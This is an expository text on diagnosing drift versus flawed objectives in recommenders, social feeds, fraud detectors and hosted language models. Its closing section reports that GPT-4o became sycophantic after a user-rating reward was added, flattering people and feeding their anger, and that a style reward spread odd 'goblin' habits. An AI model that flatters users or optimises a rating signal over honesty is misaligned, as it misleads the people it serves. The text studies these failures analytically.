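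In practice an operator would have to use the learned user model for both training and evaluation. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the model estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalized long-term system, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalized system, whose true total was 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two systems correctly but made the harmful, unpenalized one look about twice as good as it was.

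These results show that the method can work if its assumptions hold. The researchers built the simulation so that the long-term system would gain from changing people's tastes, so the results don't measure how often real recommenders do this. A real operator also wouldn't know the choice rule, but Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong rule led to worse predictions of choices, which an operator could detect.

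### The choice of comparison feed

A random feed is arguably not natural, because it affects people too. In the simulation, it moved users toward different tastes from those the two recommenders encouraged. A random feed also depends on what people have uploaded. If creators make mostly crime clips because the current recommender rewards them, a random feed will contain mostly crime clips.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how tastes would develop if users could see and consider all the available content. They accept that the random feed only approximates this, but it removes the recommender's power to select, and they use comparisons with it to flag changes for further investigation.

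A comparison feed can be useful without being neutral. If one randomly chosen group gets feed A and another gets feed B, any difference beyond chance between their later tastes is an effect of getting A rather than B. For example, an operator could show that a new recommender increased users' taste for crime clips relative to January's recommender or a random feed, but not relative to no influence at all. If the increase appears against several different feeds, the choice of comparison feed matters less.

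The comparison still can't show whether a new taste is bad. Someone who came to love jazz through a recommender would also count as having shifted, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalize some harmless systems.

### Users who watch more than they want to

Engagement can go up while users get less out of a site, even if their tastes haven't changed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this with a user who has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. System 2 is thoughtful and decides whether to visit the site, but it can decide to leave only when system 1 isn't interested. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

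Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. The paper calls this "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. So, for a user who visits,

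average items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 doesn't visit at all. With W set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| | v | q | p | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Clips stay interesting for longer | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Clips are harder to stop watching | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 2.0 |
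| Clips are harder still to stop watching | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Each clip tells the user less | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

The second and third rows both show sessions growing from five items to six, but users gain in one and lose in the other. An operator who sees only session lengths can't tell which has happened. In the fourth row, engagement is at the highest level moreishness can produce, and the user gets nothing from the visit. If p rises any further, the user quits, so engagement would grow steadily and then drop to zero.

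The last row shows that the problem can occur without impulsive behavior. A user who needs ten videos to learn what one good video could have taught watches more and benefits less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximizing engagement fails to maximize the user's net value, the engagement-maximizing content either is more moreish or holds interest for longer while giving less value per item.

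In this model, the operator wants users to be happy and still gets it wrong, so changing the operator's motives wouldn't be enough. Watch time is a wrong objective for some kinds of content and a good one for others, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys to find out which kinds are which. The operator could check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, or ask people how long they had wanted to stay. Users in the third row of the table would say they had wanted five items and watched six.

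The model leaves out changes in taste, because its items come from the same distribution throughout and past viewing doesn't affect what the user values. It also assumes that only the thoughtful one of the two systems reflects what the user really wants, though someone who enjoyed an evening of silly videos might disagree.

### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including replies, retweets and whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

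The study recruited 806 American users over two weeks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the emotions in it, their own reactions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

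The table shows how the algorithm's selections differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

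Internal experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, however, people preferred the chronological feed's selection to the algorithm's. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which suggests that engagement was a much worse measure of what people wanted for some kinds of content than for others. A single overall satisfaction score would have hidden this difference.

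Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted. The reranked tweets contained less anger and hostility, mostly because fewer came from the other political side and there was less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. An operator who replaced engagement with survey answers might therefore reduce anger and hostility but show people more of the views they already hold.

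The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. More importantly for diagnosis, the study covers only two weeks, so it shows that engagement overvalued some political tweets in February 2023, but not whether engagement had done so ever since Twitter adopted it. Feeling worse about the other side right after reading a tweet also does not show that the algorithm changed anyone's lasting views.

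### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is easier to date because the company wrote down what it wanted. In December 2017, Facebook's *Hard Questions* gave the aim as meaningful interactions with friends and family. The next month, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favor posts likely to start conversations and show less from publishers and businesses.

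Facebook built the first version of the new metric in just over a month, according to CNN's account of an internal note from December 21, 2017. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* cites press reports that a like earned a post one point, a reaction such as an angry face earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Ten significant comments from people furious about a post would therefore earn it three times as many points as 100 likes, before any adjustment for how well the people knew each other.

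When Facebook adopted the new metric, it already knew that comments overvalued at least some kinds of posts. Its *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), published when the company was surveying tens of thousands of users a day, explains that hoaxes could attract many comments and reshares even though people said they didn't want to see them. In his announcement, Mosseri also promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. This evidence supports the view that the objective was partly wrong from the start, though it doesn't show how wrong it was.

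The gap may also have grown as publishers responded. Later in 2018, BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complained to Facebook about the change, according to documents that The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing it or arguing about race, while the company struggled to reach people with its videos and articles about self-care and animals. This gave publishers a reason to make more divisive posts. If they did, comments became a weaker sign of meaningful interaction than they had been in January.

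Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found Facebook's 2018 ranking change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook disputed that the change was a major break. A spokeswoman told CNN the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking, and had tested several versions of the new metric before launch. If so, some of the same problems probably existed before 2018.

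Another spokesperson said, in a statement carried by Canal Meio, that the metric's goal had stayed the same while the company continually updated the formula. An intended outcome can stay fixed while the recorded outcome changes many times. One update cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If Facebook had judged the two formulas only by engagement, it would have had no reason to prefer either.

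Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since published some of the signals it uses to rank comments. Its *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* lists predictions of whether a comment is relevant, insightful and respectful, and whether it will lead to meaningful replies. These predictions are closer to the stated aim than a count of comments, but somebody still has to check them against what users think.

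### Separating the explanations with experiments

The operator of the video site could distinguish the four explanations by combining three kinds of evidence, if it starts collecting them in January.

The first is a long-running holdout. The site randomly keeps 1% of its users on January's recommender and gives everyone else the updates. Events such as a famous trial affect both groups, so any difference between them comes from the updates.

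The second is randomized exposure. Every month, the site shows some users in each group a standard set of videos and records which ones they pick. Because everyone chooses from the same set, differences in their choices reflect differences in taste rather than in what the recommender offered. In January, the site also gives a random group extra crime clips for a few days, to see how they respond before their tastes have had much time to change.

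The third is a repeated survey, which asks people the next day whether their time on the site was well spent. The results might look like this:

| | Pick a crime clip from the standard set | Minutes a day | Time well spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, both groups | 30% | 30 | 60% |
| June, holdout | 34% | 31 | 60% |
| June, updated system | 45% | 36 | 52% |

The taste for crime clips rose by 4 points in the holdout, which the trial could have caused. It rose by 11 points more among users of the updated system, so the updates caused that additional rise, relative to January's recommender. The updates also added 5 minutes of viewing a day and lowered by 8 points the share of people who thought their time was well spent. With 2,000 survey answers from each group, the standard error of that drop is about 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

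The short experiment in January shows whether watch time was already a poor signal. If extra crime clips immediately made people watch longer and feel worse about it, watch time overstated the value of those clips from the start. If people were happy with the extra clips in January and only became unhappy later, the signal drifted.

Survey answers are harder to interpret when they go up. Suppose 68% of people on the updated system had said their time was well spent. The updates might have improved the service, or people might have learned to like what they were getting. The site could ask these people and the holdout group to rate the same 100 videos from the updated feed. If two thirds of the people used to the updated system thought the videos worth watching, but only half the holdout group did, the updated feed looks better partly because of tastes it helped to create. The operator then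 has to decide whose tastes count, which more data won't settle.

Platforms have run parts of this design. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists leaked Facebook documents, including a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout. Another Facebook document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. The test divided 3% of users among three conditions, based on limiting resharing and dropping part of the 2018 metric, and kept 1% as a control group. Such a test can show which change reduces inflammatory posts, but a month gives users' tastes little time to change.

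During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced their time by about a fifth. But Milli and colleagues note that the experiment found no significant effect on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months. This is some evidence against large, fast changes in political attitudes, though tastes in entertainment may be easier to change.

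### How holdouts become contaminated

A holdout is most useful if its users are unaffected by the system that everyone else gets. That is hard to arrange on a platform where people share content, and harder the longer the holdout runs.

Creators are one source of contamination. Suppose crime clips made up 20% of both groups' feeds in January. The updated recommender promotes them, so creators upload more, and by June crime clips make up 45% of the updated group's feed and 30% of the holdout's. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 15 points. If the creators' response explains the whole increase in the holdout, the true effect of the updates is 25 points. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiments couldn't capture effects of this kind, because the people with chronological feeds were still reading posts written for a platform that ranked by engagement.

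Users often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the chronological feed in their study partly reflected earlier recommendations by Twitter's algorithm. This probably made it more similar to the algorithmic feed.

Contamination can also make a difference look too large. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that in February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned ranking almost entirely off for 0.05% of users, and their experience got worse. But ranking had changed how people choose friends, according to an internal presentation from that May that Cameron and colleagues describe. When an algorithm hides boring posts, adding a distant acquaintance has little downside. Users who lost the algorithm still had the long friend lists they had built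 while relying on it, so their unranked feeds were probably worse than if Facebook had never ranked posts. The test fairly estimates the effect of switching ranking off, but it probably overstates the value of having introduced it.

The holdout's recommender can change too. If the site retrains it on everyone's clicks, it will learn from people whose tastes the updated system has shaped. If the site never retrains it, it will become outdated, like any pinned system. Some users will get tired of an old recommender and leave, and those who remain may be unusually patient or unusually fond of its choices. The site should therefore survey a random sample of everyone originally assigned to the holdout, including people who have stopped visiting.

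The site can assign whole countries or language communities to one system, so that creators, friends and viewers are mostly in the same group, but having only a few groups to compare makes the estimate much less precise. It can also start a new holdout every year, keep the old one running, and compare the two to measure what a year of updates did. Some new users can be put into the holdout from their first day, since the platform's earlier recommenders won't have shaped their tastes. For existing users, Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating their original preferences from their later choices and simulating what would have happened under a different recommender from the beginning. That method depends on the same user model that made the harmful system look twice as good as it was.

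## Fraud detection with late and missing labels

A card company can wait months to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and if it blocks the payment it may never find out. Late labels can make fraud seem to fall while it is rising, and missing labels can make a detector seem to get worse even when criminals haven't changed their behavior. The company has to correct for both before it can tell drift from a wrong objective.

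### From payment to label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a television online. Michael Manapat describes what usually follows in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe. The detector gives the payment a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the payment goes through and the shop ships the television. Weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, the shop loses the money, and the payment is labeled "fraud". If the score is above the threshold, the detector blocks the payment, so there is no dispute to label it.

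According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the detector assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. About 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If both figures describe the same traffic, at least about half of blocked payments are legitimate, because every million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments.

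The delay before a label arrives depends on who notices the fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how soon one real system blocked stolen cards after their first fraudulent payment. The system blocked 1% within an hour, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. Disputes can take much longer. Stripe waited 60 days for disputes before training on a payment, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits the delay. After that, a payment nobody disputed counts as legitimate, even if it was fraud that the cardholder didn't notice.

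### Why recent fraud looks rare

Suppose a company processes a million payments in the first week of January and another million in the first week of June. In early July, its database shows 1,000 frauds for the January week and 480 for the June week.

| Days since payment | Frauds reported, January week | Frauds reported, June week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 480 |
| 60 | 700 | not yet known |
| 120 | 1,000 | not yet known |

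Customers have had six months to dispute January's payments but only one month to dispute June's, which is why fraud seems to have halved. When January's payments were 30 days old, customers had reported only 400 frauds, and June's count at the same age is 20% higher.

The company can also estimate June's final fraud total. The maturity of a group of payments is the share of its eventual frauds that people have already reported. January's was 400 / 1,000, or 40%, at 30 days. If June's is the same, the final total will be 480 / 0.4 = 1,200. To calculate this, the company needs the date each label arrived. If the software replaces "no dispute" with "fraud" and doesn't record when, nobody can work out how many of January's frauds had been reported at 30 days.

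*Drift or Immaturity* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) proves that several standard methods for automatic drift alarms, when given incomplete labels, flag the newest group as different even if nothing has changed. More data makes this mistake more certain, because the reported rates really do differ, but only because the newest group's labels have had less time to arrive.

Yin and colleagues tested corrections on outcomes that take much longer to settle than card disputes. Classifiers trained on unfinished mortgage labels underestimated default rates for the six newest years of loans, with a median error of 59% to 66%. In a replication, correcting for maturity reduced the error in predicted rates by 73% for 1.4 million small-business loans and by 91% for 3.9 million court cases. The same calculation applies to card fraud, though the benefit may be smaller because most labels arrive within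 months.

The correction assumes that people report fraud at the same speed as before. Suppose the bank launches an app in May that alerts customers to every payment, and customers then report 48% of frauds within 30 days. June's final total would be 480 / 0.48 = 1,000, the same as January's. In one example from Yin and colleagues, events arrive 30% faster and the true rate is 10% lower, but the standard correction gives a rate 7% higher. Estimating each group's speed from its early data gave no significant improvement in any of their datasets. The bank may have to wait until June's payments are older.

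### Labels from investigators

Some labels arrive early because the company investigates suspicious payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) studies a European system in which a classifier ranks approved payments by risk and investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest ones. Its experiments assume that investigators can check 100 alerts a day and that every other label arrives after seven days.

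Most earlier research had assumed that all labels arrived at once. The team compared two ways of using the labels on 21.8 million payments from 2013 and early 2014. When one classifier was trained on investigators' labels and delayed labels together, 56.3% of its alerts were right. Training a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaging their scores raised this to 69.7%. On a second dataset, from 2014, the figure rose from 55.9% to 65.7%. One likely reason is that the few recent labels from investigators were no longer outweighed by a much larger number of older ones.

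*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a larger study by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, used more than 75 million payments. One of its classifiers received complete labels for the most recent week, which is unrealistic in practice. It did better than a classifier trained on a similar number of days from a week earlier, which suggests that payments or fraud changed enough in a week to affect detection.

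Investigators' labels are also a biased sample, because the detector chose which payments they checked. The researchers tried to correct this by giving more weight to labeled payments of kinds that investigators rarely checked, but the alerts became less precise. Investigators rarely check payments that look safe, so the correction reduced the influence of the likely frauds, which the classifier most needed to recognize. The same kind of correction worked when the researchers instead picked labels at random from payments above €500.

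*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem in insurance, where an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this kind of exploration impractical for their system because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. But a company can also learn from uninvestigated payments if it approves them and waits for disputes.

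### Payments that never get a label

Blocking a payment removes the evidence of whether it should have been blocked. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders have the same problem because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary delay. Delay that is unrelated to the model's decision and the true answer only makes performance estimates out of date, but the estimates are also biased if the decision or the true answer affects which labels appear.

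Manapat describes how selective labels can look like drift. Stripe deployed a fraud model, then trained a new one a year later with the same features and method. The new model did much worse in validation. Manapat attributes most of this decline to the first model's blocking, but agrees that criminals also adapt, which people often suspect is the cause.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,800 frauds in a month, 1,200 of them obvious and 600 subtle. The first model learns from all 1,800 and then blocks the obvious ones. A year later criminals attempt the same frauds, but only the 600 subtle ones have labels because the model blocked the rest. A new model trained and tested on those 600 faces a harder problem, so its results look worse. If it replaces the old model, it may approve the obvious frauds.

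Selective labels can even reverse a prediction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows this for models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, but doctors may still find it when symptoms or blood tests lead them to order an invasive test. The table gives an invented example of what happens to a model trained only on tested patients.

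| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with disease | 100 | 400 |
| Patients tested | 135 | 900 |
| Tested patients with disease | 90 | 360 |
| Disease rate among the tested | 67% | 40% |
| Disease rate among the untested | 1% | 40% |

A normal ECG is a good sign overall. But doctors test people with normal ECGs mainly when something else is wrong, so the model learns that a normal ECG means high risk.

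The real models showed this pattern. Among patients who had cardiac catheterization, three models predicted well who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the same models did worse than chance at predicting serious heart events within 30 days, with areas of 0.381 to 0.478. The models were scored on different outcomes in the two groups because untested patients had no stent or bypass labels. This difference can't fully explain the drop, though, since models trained at another hospital to recognize particular types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients.

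If staff approve risky-looking payments only after phoning the customer, nearly all the approved payments of that kind will be legitimate. A fraud detector trained on approved payments could then wrongly learn that risky-looking payments are safe.

In the heart study's simulations, weighting patients by their ECGs alone didn't correct the reversal. Weighting them by their true chance of being tested did, but that chance depended on information the model didn't have. A payment company can avoid this problem by setting each payment's chance of being labeled.

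### Approving a random share of would-be blocks

To get the missing labels, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then waited for disputes. It weighted each of these payments by one over its probability of approval, to account for similar payments that the detector blocked. For example, a payment with a 1 in 20 chance of approval gets a weight of 20.

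The simplest version gives every payment that would normally be blocked the same probability of being let through. Manapat recommends a higher probability near the threshold, where the detector is least certain, and a very low one for payments that are almost certainly fraud. Suppose a company handles a million payments a month and normally blocks the 2,000 that score above 50.

| | Scores 50 to 80 | Scores above 80 |
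|---|---|---|
| Would-be blocks | 1,200 | 800 |
| Chance of approval | 10% | 2.5% |
| Approved at random | 120 | 20 |
| Found to be fraud | 48 | 18 |
| Weight | 10 | 40 |
| Estimated frauds | 480 | 720 |

The company estimates that 1,200 of the 2,000 payments the rule would have blocked were fraud, so the detector's estimated precision is 60%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Without the weights, the company would divide 66 frauds by 140 approvals and get 47%, which is too low because it approved a larger share of the less suspicious payments. If another 600 frauds scored below 50, criminals attempted about 1,800 in all, and the blocking rule identifies two thirds of them.

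The same sample shows what would happen under a different threshold. If the company blocked only scores above 80, precision would be 90%, but the company would catch only 720 of the 1,800 frauds, or 40%. It could test new models on this sample without running a separate experiment for each. It should also use the weights when it trains a new model, so that obvious frauds count in proportion to how often criminals attempt them.

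At an average loss of $100, the 66 approved frauds cost $6,600 a month. The company also completes 74 legitimate sales that it would otherwise have refused. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many approvals and cost about $26,400 a month in fraud. A company that can't afford this can combine several months of data, but then it will notice changes later.

Very low approval probabilities make the estimates unstable. One more fraud among the 20 high-scoring approvals would add 40 to the estimated total. At Stripe, a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of approval counted as 10,000 payments, and the reported precision and recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

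The calculation also works only if payments are independent, but a thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore suggests approving or blocking the whole checkout session at random instead of each attempt.

Some companies rely on assumptions about blocked payments instead of approving some at random. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud detector for eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. For blocked payments, the training reward depended on the newest risk model's score. In a test on payments from April to July 2026, at a threshold that caught 80% of fraudulent money, 55.15% of the money the new detector blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47.09% for the existing detector.

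That 8-point gain was measured on the four months pooled together. Within individual months, the difference ranged from −0.6 to +3.5 points, so much of the pooled gain may come from combining months with different kinds of fraud. The test also needed labels, so it can't show whether the new detector is right about payments the old one blocked. If the newest risk model is wrong about those payments, training will pass on its errors.

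### Changes in fraud and customer behavior

Even without late or missing labels, the detector may perform worse because criminals have changed their tactics. This is a concept shift if kinds of payments that used to be safe are now often fraudulent. The label "unauthorized payment" still means what it did in January, so the objective may be sound and the model out of date.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports a sudden change in fraud in nine weeks of data from a production system affiliated with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The data included 16,140 payments, of which 813 were fraudulent. In week 8 the number of frauds jumped from 90 to 235, and 206 of those came from a coordinated attack using small payments. A conventional model missed much of the attack even with periodic retraining, because its latest version predated the attack. With a label delay of two weeks, no system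 could have learned from the attack's outcomes in time.

Customers' behavior can change as well. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that alerts in their 2013 data became much less precise in December, which they attribute to Christmas shopping. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls for methods to separate the gradual adaptation of criminals from sudden changes caused by updates to a shopping platform. But the attack in week 8 was also sudden, so the speed of a change is not a reliable way to tell whether criminals or a platform update caused it.

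A better test is whether the scores of legitimate payments or of frauds have moved. If customers have changed, more legitimate payments get high scores, while the detector still catches the same share of fraud. If criminals have changed, more frauds get low scores. The company can make both comparisons because the random approvals give it outcomes above the threshold as well as below it.

Precision can fall because fraud has become rarer, even if the detector is as good as before. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 500 payments a month. With 1,000 frauds a month, its precision is 800 / 1,300, or 62%. With 250, it is 200 / 700, or 29%. In the eBay test, the existing detector's precision, measured in money, fell from 61% in April to 19% in May. Qu and colleagues read the labels on September 1, when May's payments were at least three months old, so late labels probably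 explain little of the fall. They attribute the monthly differences to a changing mix of fraud, but precision alone isn't enough to tell whether criminals had learned to avoid the detector.

### Objectives that count the wrong thing

A fraud detector can also have a wrong objective from the start. The problems in June may look the same as those caused by drift, but an investigator can use January's records to tell the two causes apart.

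| Problem in June | Evidence of drift | Evidence of a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| The company catches most frauds but loses a lot of money | In January it also stopped most of the money | In January it already missed the expensive frauds |
| Good customers complain about declined cards | Few of January's random approvals were legitimate | Many of January's random approvals were legitimate |
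| The detector blocks honest people who later dispute purchases | Nearly all of January's disputes involved stolen cards | Many of January's disputes were about late or faulty goods |

The company should compare both months at the same label age and check that its detector didn't change between them. Tan and colleagues report that newer releases of three language models did worse on their fraud test than earlier ones.

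Their results also show how counting cases can mislead. They compared a standard detector with a language model that examined each customer's recent payments. The language model caught 5.0 percentage points more of the frauds but 7.6 points less of the stolen money, so a company that counted only cases would have chosen the system that missed more of the money. During the week 8 attack, the language model caught 38.4 points more of the frauds, but on a separate group of 55 high-value frauds it caught 16.4 points fewer. With added rules drawn from older confirmed mistakes, it caught 12.3 points more of the frauds and 11.7 points more of the money than the standard detector. The researchers tested the systems by replaying past payments, so the results don't show how criminals would have responded.

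Counting losses is still not enough if the company ignores the customers it wrongly declines. A simple cost function includes both:

cost = money lost to approved fraud + c × number of legitimate payments declined

Here c is the cost of turning away one good customer, including future sales the company loses. If a share p of some group of payments is fraudulent and the average loss is L, blocking the group saves money only when

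p > c / (L + c)

With L = $100 and c = $40, the company should block a group of payments if more than 29% of them are fraudulent. It should therefore block payments with scores between 50 and 80, of which 40% are fraudulent. If c, the cost of losing a good customer, is $80 instead, the cutoff rises to 44% and the company should approve those payments. Leaving customers out of the objective sets c to zero, which makes blocking any payment with the slightest risk of fraud look worthwhile.

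Some companies instead limit the harm to customers by intervening in a fixed share of payments. Ant International, a payment company, intervenes in 0.5%. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test there of a new detector against the previous one, with the same share for both. With the new detector, chargeback losses were 37.7% lower by amount, and overall losses were 37.9% lower. Since the two detectors ran side by side, a change in criminals' tactics over time is unlikely to explain the difference. The test can't show whether 0.5% is the right share, because neither loss figure includes the sales lost when the company stops an honest customer.

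The definition of fraud needs the same scrutiny. Someone may dispute a payment because their television never arrived, but blocking their card wouldn't have stopped a thief. Qu and colleagues count only chargebacks for unauthorized payments as fraud, while Tan and colleagues told their language model to define fraud as a payment the user is likely to dispute.

If the company trains on all disputes and a courier strike in May delays thousands of parcels, its signal has drifted. Retraining on June's disputes would teach the detector to block customers of shops with slow deliveries. The company can check whether the signal was already poor in January by reading the reasons customers gave in a random sample of that month's disputes and comparing them with delivery records.

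## Incidents of unannounced changes in language models

A payment company can search its own records for the cause of a decline, but people who use a hosted language model usually can't. They notice that the replies have changed and depend on the provider to find out why and tell them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published explanations of several such incidents since April 2025, and the causes varied widely.

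### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI hadn't drawn attention to the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. By Sunday, April 27, its staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

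OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout, OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

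An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the same error affects both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

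The evidence favors a wrong objective over a drifting one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so a reward that favored agreeable replies conflicted with the company's stated intent from the start.

OpenAI also says that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. This input shift may explain why the flattery did so much harm, though it can't explain why the model's behavior changed over a few days. Suppose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overrate flattering replies by 0.30 on personal questions and by 0.02 on everything else. If personal questions rise from 5% to 20% of conversations, the average error more than doubles, from 0.034 to 0.076.

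OpenAI does not report a crossed comparison that would separate the two effects. It also does not report retraining the model without the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much that reward mattered. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part. It calls its explanation an early assessment. The case for a wrong objective is good, but it is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed.

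### A reward for goblins

OpenAI has published better evidence about a stranger case. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. This caused little alarm until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures.

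OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI took this as evidence that the cause wasn't an internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. The figure isn't conclusive by itself, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

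OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the ones that mentioned these creatures higher. Since the task was the same, users' interests can't explain the difference.

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own writing as training data. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and then of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

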